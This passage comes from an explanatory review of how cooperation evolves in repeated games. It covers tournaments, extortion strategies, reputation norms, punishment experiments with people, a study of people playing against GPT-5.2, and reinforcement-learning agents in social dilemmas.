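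Axelrod also simulated what would happen if each entry's share of the population grew with its score. An entry by Paul Harrington had finished eighth in the tournament by probing for opponents it could exploit. It spread at first, but the entries it exploited died out, and then it did too. An exploitative strategy can therefore do well against a fixed list of opponents but fail in a population where the strategies it exploits can disappear.

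Tit for tat also did well partly because of the opponents it faced. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the second tournament's surviving code and reran the event 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the repetitions, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. Borufsen's program resembles tit for tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, and it checks every 25 moves whether its opponent is playing at random or mostly defecting. Across the field, programs cooperated on 75 percent of moves. Many entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with similar strategies.

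When Knight and colleagues combined the original entries with more than 200 later strategies, tit for tat dropped out of the top sixteen. Eleven of those sixteen had been optimised for score by a computer. The leading strategies cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker opponents. They cooperated on 70 to 82 percent of moves, compared with 63 percent for the whole field. This is mixed evidence for the idea that outcome rewards favour good conduct, since optimising for score produced both the cooperation and the apparent exploitation.

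### Mistakes, and the successors of tit for tat

In Axelrod's tournaments, every move was carried out as intended. Real agents make errors, and two tit-for-tat players handle them badly. If one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another error either restores cooperation or leads to constant defection. If errors are rare and the game is long, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. Each player averages 2.25 points per round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

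Generous tit for tat fixes this by sometimes cooperating after the partner has defected. Nowak gives the forgiveness rate as 1 − c/b, which is two times in three for the lending firms. At that rate, a firm that refuses to lend once just breaks even, because it saves 1 but has a one-in-three chance of losing a loan worth 3 in the next round. If its partner forgave more often, the firm would gain by refusing.

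Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move went well and changes it otherwise. If one of two such players defects by accident, it does well and defects again, while its partner does badly and switches to defection. Both then do badly in a single round of mutual defection and switch back to cooperation. This mild punishment deters a very patient player only if b is more than twice c, and with the 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs it does not deter any player who discounts the future.

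Win-stay, lose-shift is also more exploitative than generous tit for tat. If it defects by accident against someone who never retaliates, it gets a higher payoff and keeps defecting. This helps protect the population from defectors. Unconditional cooperators do as well as tit for tat when nobody defects, so they can multiply until there are enough of them for defectors to invade. Win-stay, lose-shift exploits them before that happens. In Nowak's summary, tit for tat is good at starting cooperation among defectors, while win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it.

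Noise also changed the tournament results. When Knight and colleagues gave each move in the original field a 1 percent chance of going wrong, overall cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit for tat fell below Borufsen's entry, which came tenth. The winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, slightly less than average. The entrants had no warning of errors, so many had written nothing to deal with them. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse conditions.

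### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can impose a lopsided split whatever the other does. Almost everybody had assumed that such a strategy could not exist. The folk theorem also allows very unequal equilibria, but those require both players to expect the same unequal pattern.

The strategy needs to remember only the previous round. Suppose the buyer in the parts example wants its gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times the supplier's. It can follow this rule:

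| What happened last month | Chance that the buyer is honest this month |
|---|---|
| Both were honest | 11/13 |
| Only the buyer was honest | 1/2 |
| Only the supplier was honest | 7/26 |
| Both cheated | 0 |

The supplier can now raise its own average only by being honest more often, and each gain it makes gives the buyer a gain three times as large. The supplier does best by being honest every month, in which case it averages 1.91, while the buyer cheats in four months out of eleven and averages 3.73. If the supplier always cheats, both get 1. Rules with a higher multiple push the buyer's average towards 4.33, but they leave the supplier with hardly more than 1 and almost no reason to cooperate.

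Press and Dyson's result depends on what the victim can do. They assume a very long game without discounting, an extortioner that sticks to its rule, and a victim that adjusts its play only to raise its own score. In their simulations, such victims always learned to cooperate fully with the extortioner, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this must happen. An AI agent that learns from its own reward against a fixed opponent fits this description fairly well. A victim that understands it is being extorted, and thinks the extortioner might relent, can instead hold out for a fairer split by refusing to cooperate, though this lowers both players' scores.

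People do hold out against extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortionate co-players outscored every human they faced but earned less than the generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. However, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and participants knew that they faced a computer. That experiment is closer to Press and Dyson's assumptions, because holding out is pointless if a program will never change its strategy. It is also closer to the position of a person who bargains with an AI agent.

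### Why generosity can beat extortion

Extortion does much worse when it has to spread through a population. Once extortioners are common, they meet each other. If each insists on three times the other's gain, the only gain that satisfies both is zero, so both end up defecting. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that even extortioners that can recognise each other would not keep that advantage, because their opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition.

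Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for the strategies that win instead. A generous player ensures that it bears the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation, whereas an extortioner ensures that it takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. For the lending firms, mutual cooperation earns each side 2. Suppose a generous firm sets its partner's loss at 0.6 times its own. If the partner's refusals reduce the generous firm's payoff to 1, the generous firm loses 1 and the partner loses 0.6, which leaves the partner with 1.4.

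So a generous player loses to every defector it meets. It can still spread, because generous players earn the full 2 from one another and defectors do not. Stewart and Plotkin prove that such a strategy resists replacement by any other strategy, including ones with longer memories, if the partner's share of the loss is at least

(N + 1)/(2N − 1)

times the generous player's own, where N is the size of the population. In a population of 100 the ratio must be at least 0.51, so the generous player may absorb at most about twice the loss it passes on. In a population of ten, the minimum is 0.58. At N = 2 it reaches 1, which leaves no room for generosity.

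In a population of two, each player compares itself only with its opponent, so a player gets copied by outscoring that opponent, which generous players never do. In a large population, a player's score comes from all its matches, and each match involves only one of the many players it compares itself with. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations fit this explanation. Populations of 100 that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, large populations spent more than a hundred times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Extortioners flourished in very small populations.

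The formula assumes weak selection, meaning that earnings only slightly affect who copies whom, and random meetings within a single population. The single-population assumption matters for dealings between people and AI. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also finds that extortion cannot be the end point of evolution within one population, although it can help cooperation get started. But the paper shows that extortion can work between two species, for example by letting a host enslave the microbes that live inside it. Hosts play only against microbes, so they avoid the meetings with other hosts that would make extortion fail in a single population.

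How a developer compares agents therefore affects which strategies are selected. Promoting the higher scorer in each pair selects for extortion, while promoting agents by their total earnings across many partners can select for generosity, at least where the partners can withhold cooperation. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) draws the same contrast between "partners", which do well in large populations, and "rivals", which do well head to head. It also identifies strategies that are both, including one called CAPRI, which cooperates fully with a willing partner but never lets an opponent outscore it.

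### Reputation among strangers

None of this helps with a firm that you will never meet again. Indirect reciprocity means treating someone according to how they have treated others, and Nowak gives it a condition of the same form:

q > c/b,

where q is the chance of knowing the other party's reputation. Suppose the lending firms now meet only once, and lend to anyone they don't know to be a defector. A helpful firm earns 3 − 1 = 2 per meeting. A defector borrows successfully only from firms that have not heard about it, so it earns 3(1 − q). If half the firms know its record, it gets 1.5 and helping pays better. If only a fifth do, it gets 2.4 and refusing pays. The break-even point is again 1/3.

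The condition covers how often information must arrive, but players also need a rule for what counts as bad conduct. The simplest is Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's image scoring, which counts every act of help as good and every refusal as bad. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts later work showing that cooperation under image scoring breaks down when players make errors. The rule also gives players no reason to punish defectors. A firm that refuses to lend to a notorious defector damages its own record, so it does better to lend and let another firm refuse.

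More refined rules take account of the reputation of the agent who was refused help. Under simple standing, an agent can refuse to help one with a bad reputation without damaging its own. Stern judging also allows this, but gives a bad reputation to any agent that helps a bad one. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, favour this rule because it is unambiguous.

| What a firm does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
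|---|---|---|---|
| Lends to a good firm | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good firm | bad | bad | bad |
| Lends to a bad firm | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad firm | bad | good | good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically through rules that can also depend on the acting party's own reputation. With two possible reputations, there are 4,096 combinations of a way to judge others and a way to act. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, sustain nearly full cooperation and keep defectors out even when players make some errors. Simple standing and stern judging are among them. All eight follow the table for conduct towards good parties but differ on conduct towards bad ones.

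Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees about each player's reputation, as if "a central authority" assigned it (*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*). *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) drops that assumption and lets each player keep its own list of who is good. A single mistake can then lead to further disagreements. Suppose firm A wrongly believes that firm B once cheated, and refuses to lend to it. Onlookers who think well of B now mark A as bad. If one of them later refuses to lend to A, anyone who missed the first refusal still considers A good and marks that onlooker as bad too.

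In the simulations, one of the eight strategies at a time competed with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors in a population of 50. The recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. Players saw 90 percent of the interactions between others and misread 5 percent of what they saw. Four of the eight strategies, including simple standing and stern judging, dominated the population less than 1 percent of the time, and defectors dominated it nearly all the rest. A fifth strategy dominated half the time, but only because its followers came to regard everyone as bad and helped nobody. Two more dominated for a quarter to a third of the time, in a cycle where unconditional cooperators displaced them and defectors then displaced the cooperators.

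Only the rule called consistent standing did well, and it predominated in the population 89 percent of the time. It resembles stern judging, but expects two parties in bad standing to help each other, which lets them regain good standing. Even so, the average rate of cooperation rarely exceeded 65 percent. Information was plentiful, with q at 0.9, well above the 0.2 that Nowak's condition requires when b/c is 5, but the players disagreed about what the information meant, and this limited cooperation.

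Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms which fail when opinions are private may work if people discuss what they saw and reach agreement. A marketplace for AI agents could get a similar effect from one public rating that everyone uses. But these models assume that reports are honest. In those where a single observer tells everyone else what happened, the observer never lies to protect a friend or harm a competitor. The models show how a truthful record can support cooperation, but they don't explain why anyone would keep it truthful.

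### Choosing partners

In the models so far, players respond to bad treatment by withholding help from whomever they happen to meet. Often they can look for another partner instead. In 1994 the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein called such situations biological markets, in which animals compete to be chosen as mates or partners.

The freedom to leave also benefits cheats, who can move on before anyone retaliates. If honest firms stay together, cheated firms leave at once, and nobody knows a stranger's record, then a cheat needs a new partner every month. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cheat earns 5h + (1 − h), or 1 + 4h, per month, where h is the share of honest firms among those looking for partners. An honest firm may lose a few months to cheats, but then earns 3 a month with an honest partner. A patient firm therefore does better by being honest only if fewer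 than half of the firms looking for partners are honest.

When honest firms keep their partners for years, few of them are looking for new ones, so a cheat mostly meets other cheats. Shorter relationships mean more honest firms are searching, which makes it easier for a cheat to find one. Delays in finding a new partner also favor honesty. If a cheat always finds an honest partner but earns nothing while searching, honesty is more profitable than cheating once the search takes more than two thirds of a month on average. An AI agent that can find a new counterparty in seconds faces almost no such delay.

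Partner choice has a stronger effect when records are visible, because a good reputation then brings better partners as well as better treatment. But the traits that spread are the ones choosers look for. If customers pick the agent that sounds most confident, confident-sounding agents will spread whether or not they are right. Partners also choose for usefulness, so an honest agent with little to offer may still have no partners.

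### Punishment can stabilise any norm

In larger groups, withholding help is a clumsy way to punish a cheat because it also hurts honest members. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, modelled punishment that falls on the offender alone. They found that it can sustain cooperation but, troublingly, can also sustain any other behaviour, even one that doesn't benefit the group.

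Suppose ten firms have a norm that costs each of them 1 a month to follow. If one firm breaks it, each of the other nine spends 0.1 to impose a loss of 0.5 on it. The offender saves 1 but loses 4.5, so it does better to comply. But punishers provide a public good, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, and members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit them. The strategies that Boyd and Richerson call moralistic remove this advantage by also punishing those who fail to punish. A firm that declined to punish would then save 0.1 and lose 4.5. Once everyone complies, the threat costs little to maintain because there is hardly anyone to punish.

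This calculation does not include the norm's benefit, so the result is the same whether the norm is to deliver sound parts, to wear a green tie, or never to tell a customer about a defect in another firm's product. Under the last norm, the honest firm is punished. Boyd and Richerson conclude that moralistic strategies can stabilise any behaviour that is costly to the individual, whether or not it benefits the group, which extends the folk theorem's lesson to evolving populations.

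Competition between groups could still favor good norms over bad ones. In the last of Nowak's five mechanisms, groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, and each split drives another group extinct. If selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperation can evolve when b/c exceeds 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. If groups have at most ten members, the benefit of helping must exceed 1.5 times its cost when there are twenty groups, and six times its cost when there are only two. A handful of large AI companies or platforms would be closer to the second case. Groups succeed in this competition by benefiting their own members, so a group that jointly deceives its customers could win.

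## Experiments and market records with people

In theory, a patient player has no reason to cheat a partner who will retaliate. To test whether people cooperate in this situation, economists pay volunteers to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that everyone knows, which serves as the discount factor δ. When the game ends, each volunteer starts another, usually with a new partner.

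Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from fifteen papers. The table gives their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game. The payoffs are like those in the parts example, except that the payoff for cheating is 4 instead of 5, so the threshold for δ is one third.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
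|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The chance of another round strongly affects how experienced players behave but hardly affects beginners. Experiments before 2000 showed only a weak effect, probably because each person played just one game per setting.

### Why passing the threshold is not enough

Across the pooled experiments, 49 percent of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game when δ was above the threshold, compared with 14 percent when it was below. So the threshold matters, but about half of players still defected when cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

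The threshold assumes that the partner starts out honest, but a real player can't be sure of that. Suppose the buyer in the parts example thinks the supplier either retaliates permanently after the first offence or cheats from the start. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and δ at 0.75, the buyer does better by being honest if the chance that the supplier is the retaliating type is at least 20 percent. With δ at the threshold of 0.5, the buyer would have to be certain that the supplier is that type. The confidence required also depends on the payoff for being cheated, which isn't in the threshold formula. If that payoff were −5 instead of 0, the buyer would need to be 60 percent confident at δ = 0.75.

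This required confidence predicts behaviour much better than the threshold does. In two of the pooled experiments, games lasted eight rounds on average, well above the threshold in both. In one, players lost little when cheated and needed only about 5 percent confidence in their partner. By the seventh game, 86 percent of them cooperated in the first round. In the other, players lost a lot when cheated, the required confidence was 35 percent, and only about a third cooperated.

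Confidence also depends on luck. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game if their partner in the previous game had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. Two groups with the same payoffs can therefore end up with different rates of cooperation.

Most of this cooperation seems to be strategic. Dal Bó and Fréchette review an experiment in which people who gave more money away in a separate task cooperated no more than others in repeated games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Most participants said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run. In another experiment, players could choose one move for a round if it was the last and a different move if it was not. They defected more in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew their partner was cooperating.

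In that respect, people behave rather like the self-interested agents of the theory, which supports applying the results to AI. But about half of the volunteers cooperated in their first round even when another round was unlikely. Later players learned from partners who had arrived willing to cooperate, so these experiments cannot show where a population of agents would end up if none were willing at the start.

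Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play against a program that they knew would retaliate permanently, so players had no human partner to be kind to and no strategy to guess. Cooperating earned more on average when δ, the probability of another round, was above 0.5. In a 2021 draft of the study, first-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7, which means about a quarter of people defected even when cooperating would have earned them more.

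### When everyone knows the last round

Backward induction implies that nobody should cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one. They found plenty of cooperation at the start, and more when the payoffs made cooperation less risky. People settled on cooperating as long as their partner did, up to some round near the end, and then defecting. They moved that round earlier as they gained experience.

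Kreps and colleagues' model, in which players pretend to be tit-for-tat types until the end is near, fits the overall pattern of this behaviour. The gradual shift towards earlier defection looks more like learning. A player who gets cheated in round eight plans to defect in round seven of the next game. People may play twenty or thirty such games in a session, while a developer can run an agent through millions, so cooperation that declines slowly among people could disappear entirely in training.

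### Punishment out of anger

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, studied groups of four in Zurich, with and without a way to punish individual members. In each of ten periods, every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor. The contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If all four contributed everything, each would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

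In some periods, members could also pay to reduce the earnings of others after seeing what each had contributed. This option to punish made a very large difference. By backward induction, it should have made none in any period, because everyone knew when the last period would be and a self-interested player would never pay to punish anybody then.

| Average contribution out of 20 | All ten periods | Last period |
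|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same group throughout, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group each period, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New group each period, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In the last period, 53 percent of people in the fixed groups contributed nothing when they could not punish each other, while 82.5 percent contributed all 20 tokens when they could. The further someone's contribution fell below the others' average, the more the others punished them. In fixed groups, 89 percent of punishments for contributing less than the full amount led to a higher contribution in the next period.

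In the first period, groups that could punish earned about 40 percent less than groups that could not. By the tenth period, they earned about 20 percent more if the group's members had stayed the same and 10 percent more if the members had changed each period.

People punished even when they would never meet the offender again, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger. In a separate questionnaire, 33 people imagined meeting a group member who had contributed 2 tokens when the others gave 14 to 18, and rated their anger at a median of 6 out of 7. Anger makes the threat of punishment credible because angry people punish even when they lose money by doing so. An agent trained only on its own earnings would have no such motive in the last period, so the high contributions in Zurich are poor evidence about how a group of such agents would behave. They are better evidence about a single agent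 among people, since people would punish it for free-riding and it could learn to contribute.

### Groups that punish the generous

The same anger can lead people to punish those who contribute most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. Each token a student spent on punishment took three tokens from its target. Students in every city punished low contributors, but in some cities they were just as harsh toward people who had contributed as much as they had or more.

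| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the sixteen cities, the option to punish did not significantly raise contributions. The more a city's students punished generous members, the less they contributed on average, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Melbourne's students cooperated least without punishment but cooperated well with it, so cooperation in one version of the game poorly predicted cooperation in the other.

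Revenge explains part of this. Students who had been punished in one period tended to punish high contributors in the next, presumably because high contributors were the most likely to have punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also found more such punishment in countries where people have less confidence in the courts and the police, or are more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. A correlation across only sixteen groups of students can't establish a cause. But the experiments give real examples of the problem Boyd and Richerson found in theory, that punishment sustains whatever norm the punishers hold. Giving AI agents the means to punish each other would therefore not be enough to make them cooperate, because somebody would also have to make sure they punish the right conduct.

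### What a good name is worth on eBay

In most markets, customers punish a bad seller by shopping elsewhere, and they rely on other customers to tell them which sellers are bad. On the auction site eBay, buyers rate sellers after each sale. In a field experiment that Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues published in 2006, an established eBay dealer sold matched sets of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more for those sold under his usual name.

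Because of that premium, a dealer who cheats and then takes a new name, as described earlier, would give up about 7.5 percent of the price of each sale until the new name had built a record. That loss might deter a dealer from cheating over a cheap postcard, but hardly from taking the money for a car and sending nothing. The experiment also compared new sellers with and without one or two negative ratings, and found no difference in what buyers would pay.

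Ratings also understate buyers' dissatisfaction. eBay originally let buyers and sellers rate each other, so a seller could answer a complaint with a negative rating of the buyer, and some unhappy buyers kept quiet to avoid this. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Even so, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis later found that the median seller had a record of 100 percent positive ratings. When so many sellers have perfect scores, the scores do little to separate good sellers from mediocre ones. Nosko and Tadelis found a more informative measure in the share of all of a seller's sales, rated or not, that earned a positive rating. This share helped predict whether a buyer would come back to eBay.

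In the models of indirect reciprocity, cooperation depends on the chance of knowing the other party's record, and every customer who keeps quiet lowers that chance. Software agents might report bad sellers without embarrassment, but they would have the same reason as people to fear retaliation. The postcard experiment measures what a good record earns but does not show how many sellers are honest because of it. Many would presumably have sent the postcards anyway.

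### People playing with a language model

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had volunteers at Lancaster University play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, which could chat with them. The volunteers knew that it was an AI. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, far above the 0.35 threshold for sustaining cooperation. The model began every game with no memory of the earlier ones. A first version, from March 2026, compared 126 participants with pairs of people in another laboratory's experiment. An October revision added a group that couldn't chat with the AI and a group of human pairs, bringing the total to 234 participants.

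| Partner and communication | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, chat before each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% |

One conversation before the game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points. The difference between human and AI partners was small by comparison and shrank to 3 points in the last three games, which could easily be due to chance.

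The low figure without chat is odd, because the AI was easy to cooperate with. It nearly always opened by cooperating and mostly played tit for tat. Against tit for tat, always cooperating earns 150 points in an average game, compared with 105 for always defecting. Yet the estimates suggest that about 40 percent of participants always defected. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected the AI to do, so these people may have distrusted it or hoped to exploit it.

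According to the March version, people cooperated with the AI by following conditional rules, without the trust they develop in one another. In the last three games, cooperation with the AI stayed at about 82 percent, while the human pairs from the other laboratory reached 94 to 99 percent. Among people who chatted only before each game, about half of those facing the AI seemed to retaliate permanently, while most of those facing a person seemed to play tit for tat, which is more forgiving.

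The October revision suggests the opposite for people who chatted before every round. Their most common strategy was now tit for tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI, each at 40 percent. Neither the March result nor the October one is secure. A player who always cooperates and one who would retaliate forever after a defection behave identically until the partner defects, and when people could chat with the AI, fewer than one round in six came after any defection. The human pairs in the March comparison had also played a noisier game, in which a player's move registered wrongly one time in ten.

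The experiment also tested whether players did what they said they would. In the cases that could be checked, players kept 94 to 98 percent of their promises to cooperate if the other side did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. Anwar and Georgalos take this as a sign that people feel bound by a promise even to a machine. However, the figures combine statements by people and the AI, and the AI made most of them. People made at most about 14 of the 108 threats checked. The result is therefore mainly about GPT-5.2, which kept its promises and often let a defection pass after threatening to punish it. The points were worth money to the participants but nothing to the model, so its good conduct does not show that it had learned that honesty is rewarded.

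## Reinforcement-learning agents in social dilemmas

Many of the laboratory volunteers arrived willing to cooperate, but a reinforcement-learning agent usually starts by acting at random and learns only from its rewards. This makes it a simpler test of which behavior reward alone produces. Since the 1990s, researchers have mostly found that two such agents, each trained on its own reward in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, learn to defect.

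### Why independent learners settle on defection

Many of these experiments use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate of the total reward, now and later, that each action will bring in each situation it can tell apart. It normally picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. After every round, it adjusts the estimate for the action it just took:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

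Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose the buyer in the parts example learns this way, with α at 0.1, δ at 0.9 and every estimate starting at 20. The future is then worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the buyer whatever it does now. If it cheats an honest supplier, it earns 5, and its estimate for cheating rises to 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 18 − 20) = 20.3. The table shows the new estimate in each of the four cases.

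| | Supplier is honest | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is honest** | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| **Buyer cheats** | 20.3 | 19.9 |

Cheating scores higher in both columns. If the supplier retaliates the next month, the buyer does badly, but the formula lowers the estimate for whatever the buyer did that month and leaves the estimate for the original cheating at 20.3.

The loss lowers the buyer's estimate for cheating only indirectly. The estimates for a month after cheating have to fall first, and then the buyer has to cheat again and update with the lower figure. Honesty gets the higher estimate once the best estimate for a month after cheating is more than 2/0.9, or about 2.2, below the best estimate for a month after honest dealing. One bad month moves an estimate by only 0.1 or 0.2, so the supplier would have to retaliate dozens of times. A buyer with no memory of last month can't learn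 this at all, because it has no separate estimates for the two kinds of month.

The supplier is unlikely to retaliate so consistently, because it is learning too. Early in training both sides act almost at random, so the buyer's choice this month doesn't affect what the supplier does next month. Cheating then earns 3 on average and honesty 1.5. Both learn to cheat, and after that a buyer that tries honesty earns 0 instead of the 1 it would get by cheating.

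The buyer's cheating also helps teach the supplier to cheat, an effect the formula leaves out. Each agent treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, so the buyer learns to cope with a cheating supplier as if its own actions could not change the supplier's behavior.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) shows that agents can fail to learn to cooperate even under very favourable conditions. The agents remembered the previous round and started as if both had just cooperated, and each round had a 95 percent chance of being followed by another. The reward was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, so the threat of permanent retaliation could sustain cooperation even if cheating earned as much as 20. Yet the agents cooperated reliably only when cheating a cooperator earned less than cooperating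 with one.

These agents used a different learning rule from Q-learning, which suggests the problem is more general. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that tit for tat can spread in evolutionary models because players who use it meet one another, whereas a lone learner paired with a defector has no partner who plays it.

### When cooperating and defecting take skill

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects by choosing one of two moves. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games in which cooperating or defecting takes a long series of moves. They trained pairs of independent Q-learners in two small video-game worlds, using neural networks to estimate the value of each action.

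In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which earn 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or where removals lasted longer. They fired much less where apples were plentiful, because an agent there could not have collected all the apples even by itself and so had little to gain from aggression.

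To find out which kind of dilemma this was, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful agents from the rich worlds and aggressive ones from the poor worlds, and matched them against each other. They used the average scores as the payoffs T, R, P and S. When these payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and when one catches it, every wolf nearby receives a reward. The wolves hunted together more when a joint catch earned a larger bonus or when the reward reached wolves farther away. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

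In both games, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more, the opposite of what the repeated-game threshold would suggest. In Gathering, firing the beam takes time now and brings extra apples later, so an agent that gives more weight to future rewards has more reason to fire. Patience favours cooperation only if defecting hurts the defector later.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to learning difficulty, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. This suggests that greater capability makes agents better at whichever behaviour is harder, whether or not it is cooperative.

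In 2017, Julien Pérolat and colleagues applied the same approach to a common-pool resource, a stock that several parties share and can exhaust. In their game, apples grew back only if the agents left other apples nearby. The agents first learned to harvest so efficiently that they destroyed the stock. Later in training, they learned to knock one another out of the game with a beam. This left fewer agents harvesting at any time, so the stock lasted longer without any agent having to learn restraint.

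### Adding a partner that reliably retaliates

Researchers have since found several ways to get learning agents to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that follows a version of tit for tat in games with many moves. They trained one pair of agents selfishly, which produced a defecting policy, and another pair on the sum of both players' rewards, which produced a cooperative one. Their agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner gains from each departure from cooperation. Once those gains pass a set limit, the agent switches to the defecting policy until the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

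They tested it in Coins, a game on a five-by-five board. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table gives average scores for the player named on the left.

| | Against a cooperator | Against a selfish agent | Against the tit-for-tat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Selfish agent** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
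| **Tit-for-tat agent** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Two selfish agents took every coin they could and ended up with 2 points each, while two tit-for-tat agents earned 63 each. However, the designers had built in the tit-for-tat agents' cooperation by rewarding agents for each other's gains and writing the rule for retaliation.

They then kept one player's policy fixed and trained a new agent against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own points. The new agent learned to take all the coins when its partner always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent. Treating the partner as a fixed part of the environment did no harm here because the partner's policy was fixed and the partner retaliated reliably. An outcome reward can therefore teach cooperation if someone has already supplied a partner that reliably reciprocates.

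### Choosing partners and tracking reputations

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi got Q-learners to cooperate by changing only the environment. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and each received only its own payoff. When paired at random, they all learned to defect. Cooperation emerged in stages when they instead took turns choosing a partner after seeing every other agent's last move.

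At first all the agents defected. By about 2,500 rounds of training, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated and then defect against them. But cooperators played more often because they were picked more often, and some of those encounters went well for them. From about 5,000 rounds, agents increasingly learned to defect against partners whose last move was a defection. After about 15,000 rounds, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move.

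Anastassacos and colleagues call this strategy tit for tat, but it is closer to indirect reciprocity because the partner's last move was often against another agent. Agents that punished a defector damaged their own records, as under image scoring, and others chose them less often. Unconditional cooperators avoided this damage and earned the most for part of the training, while the agents that punished limited the defectors.

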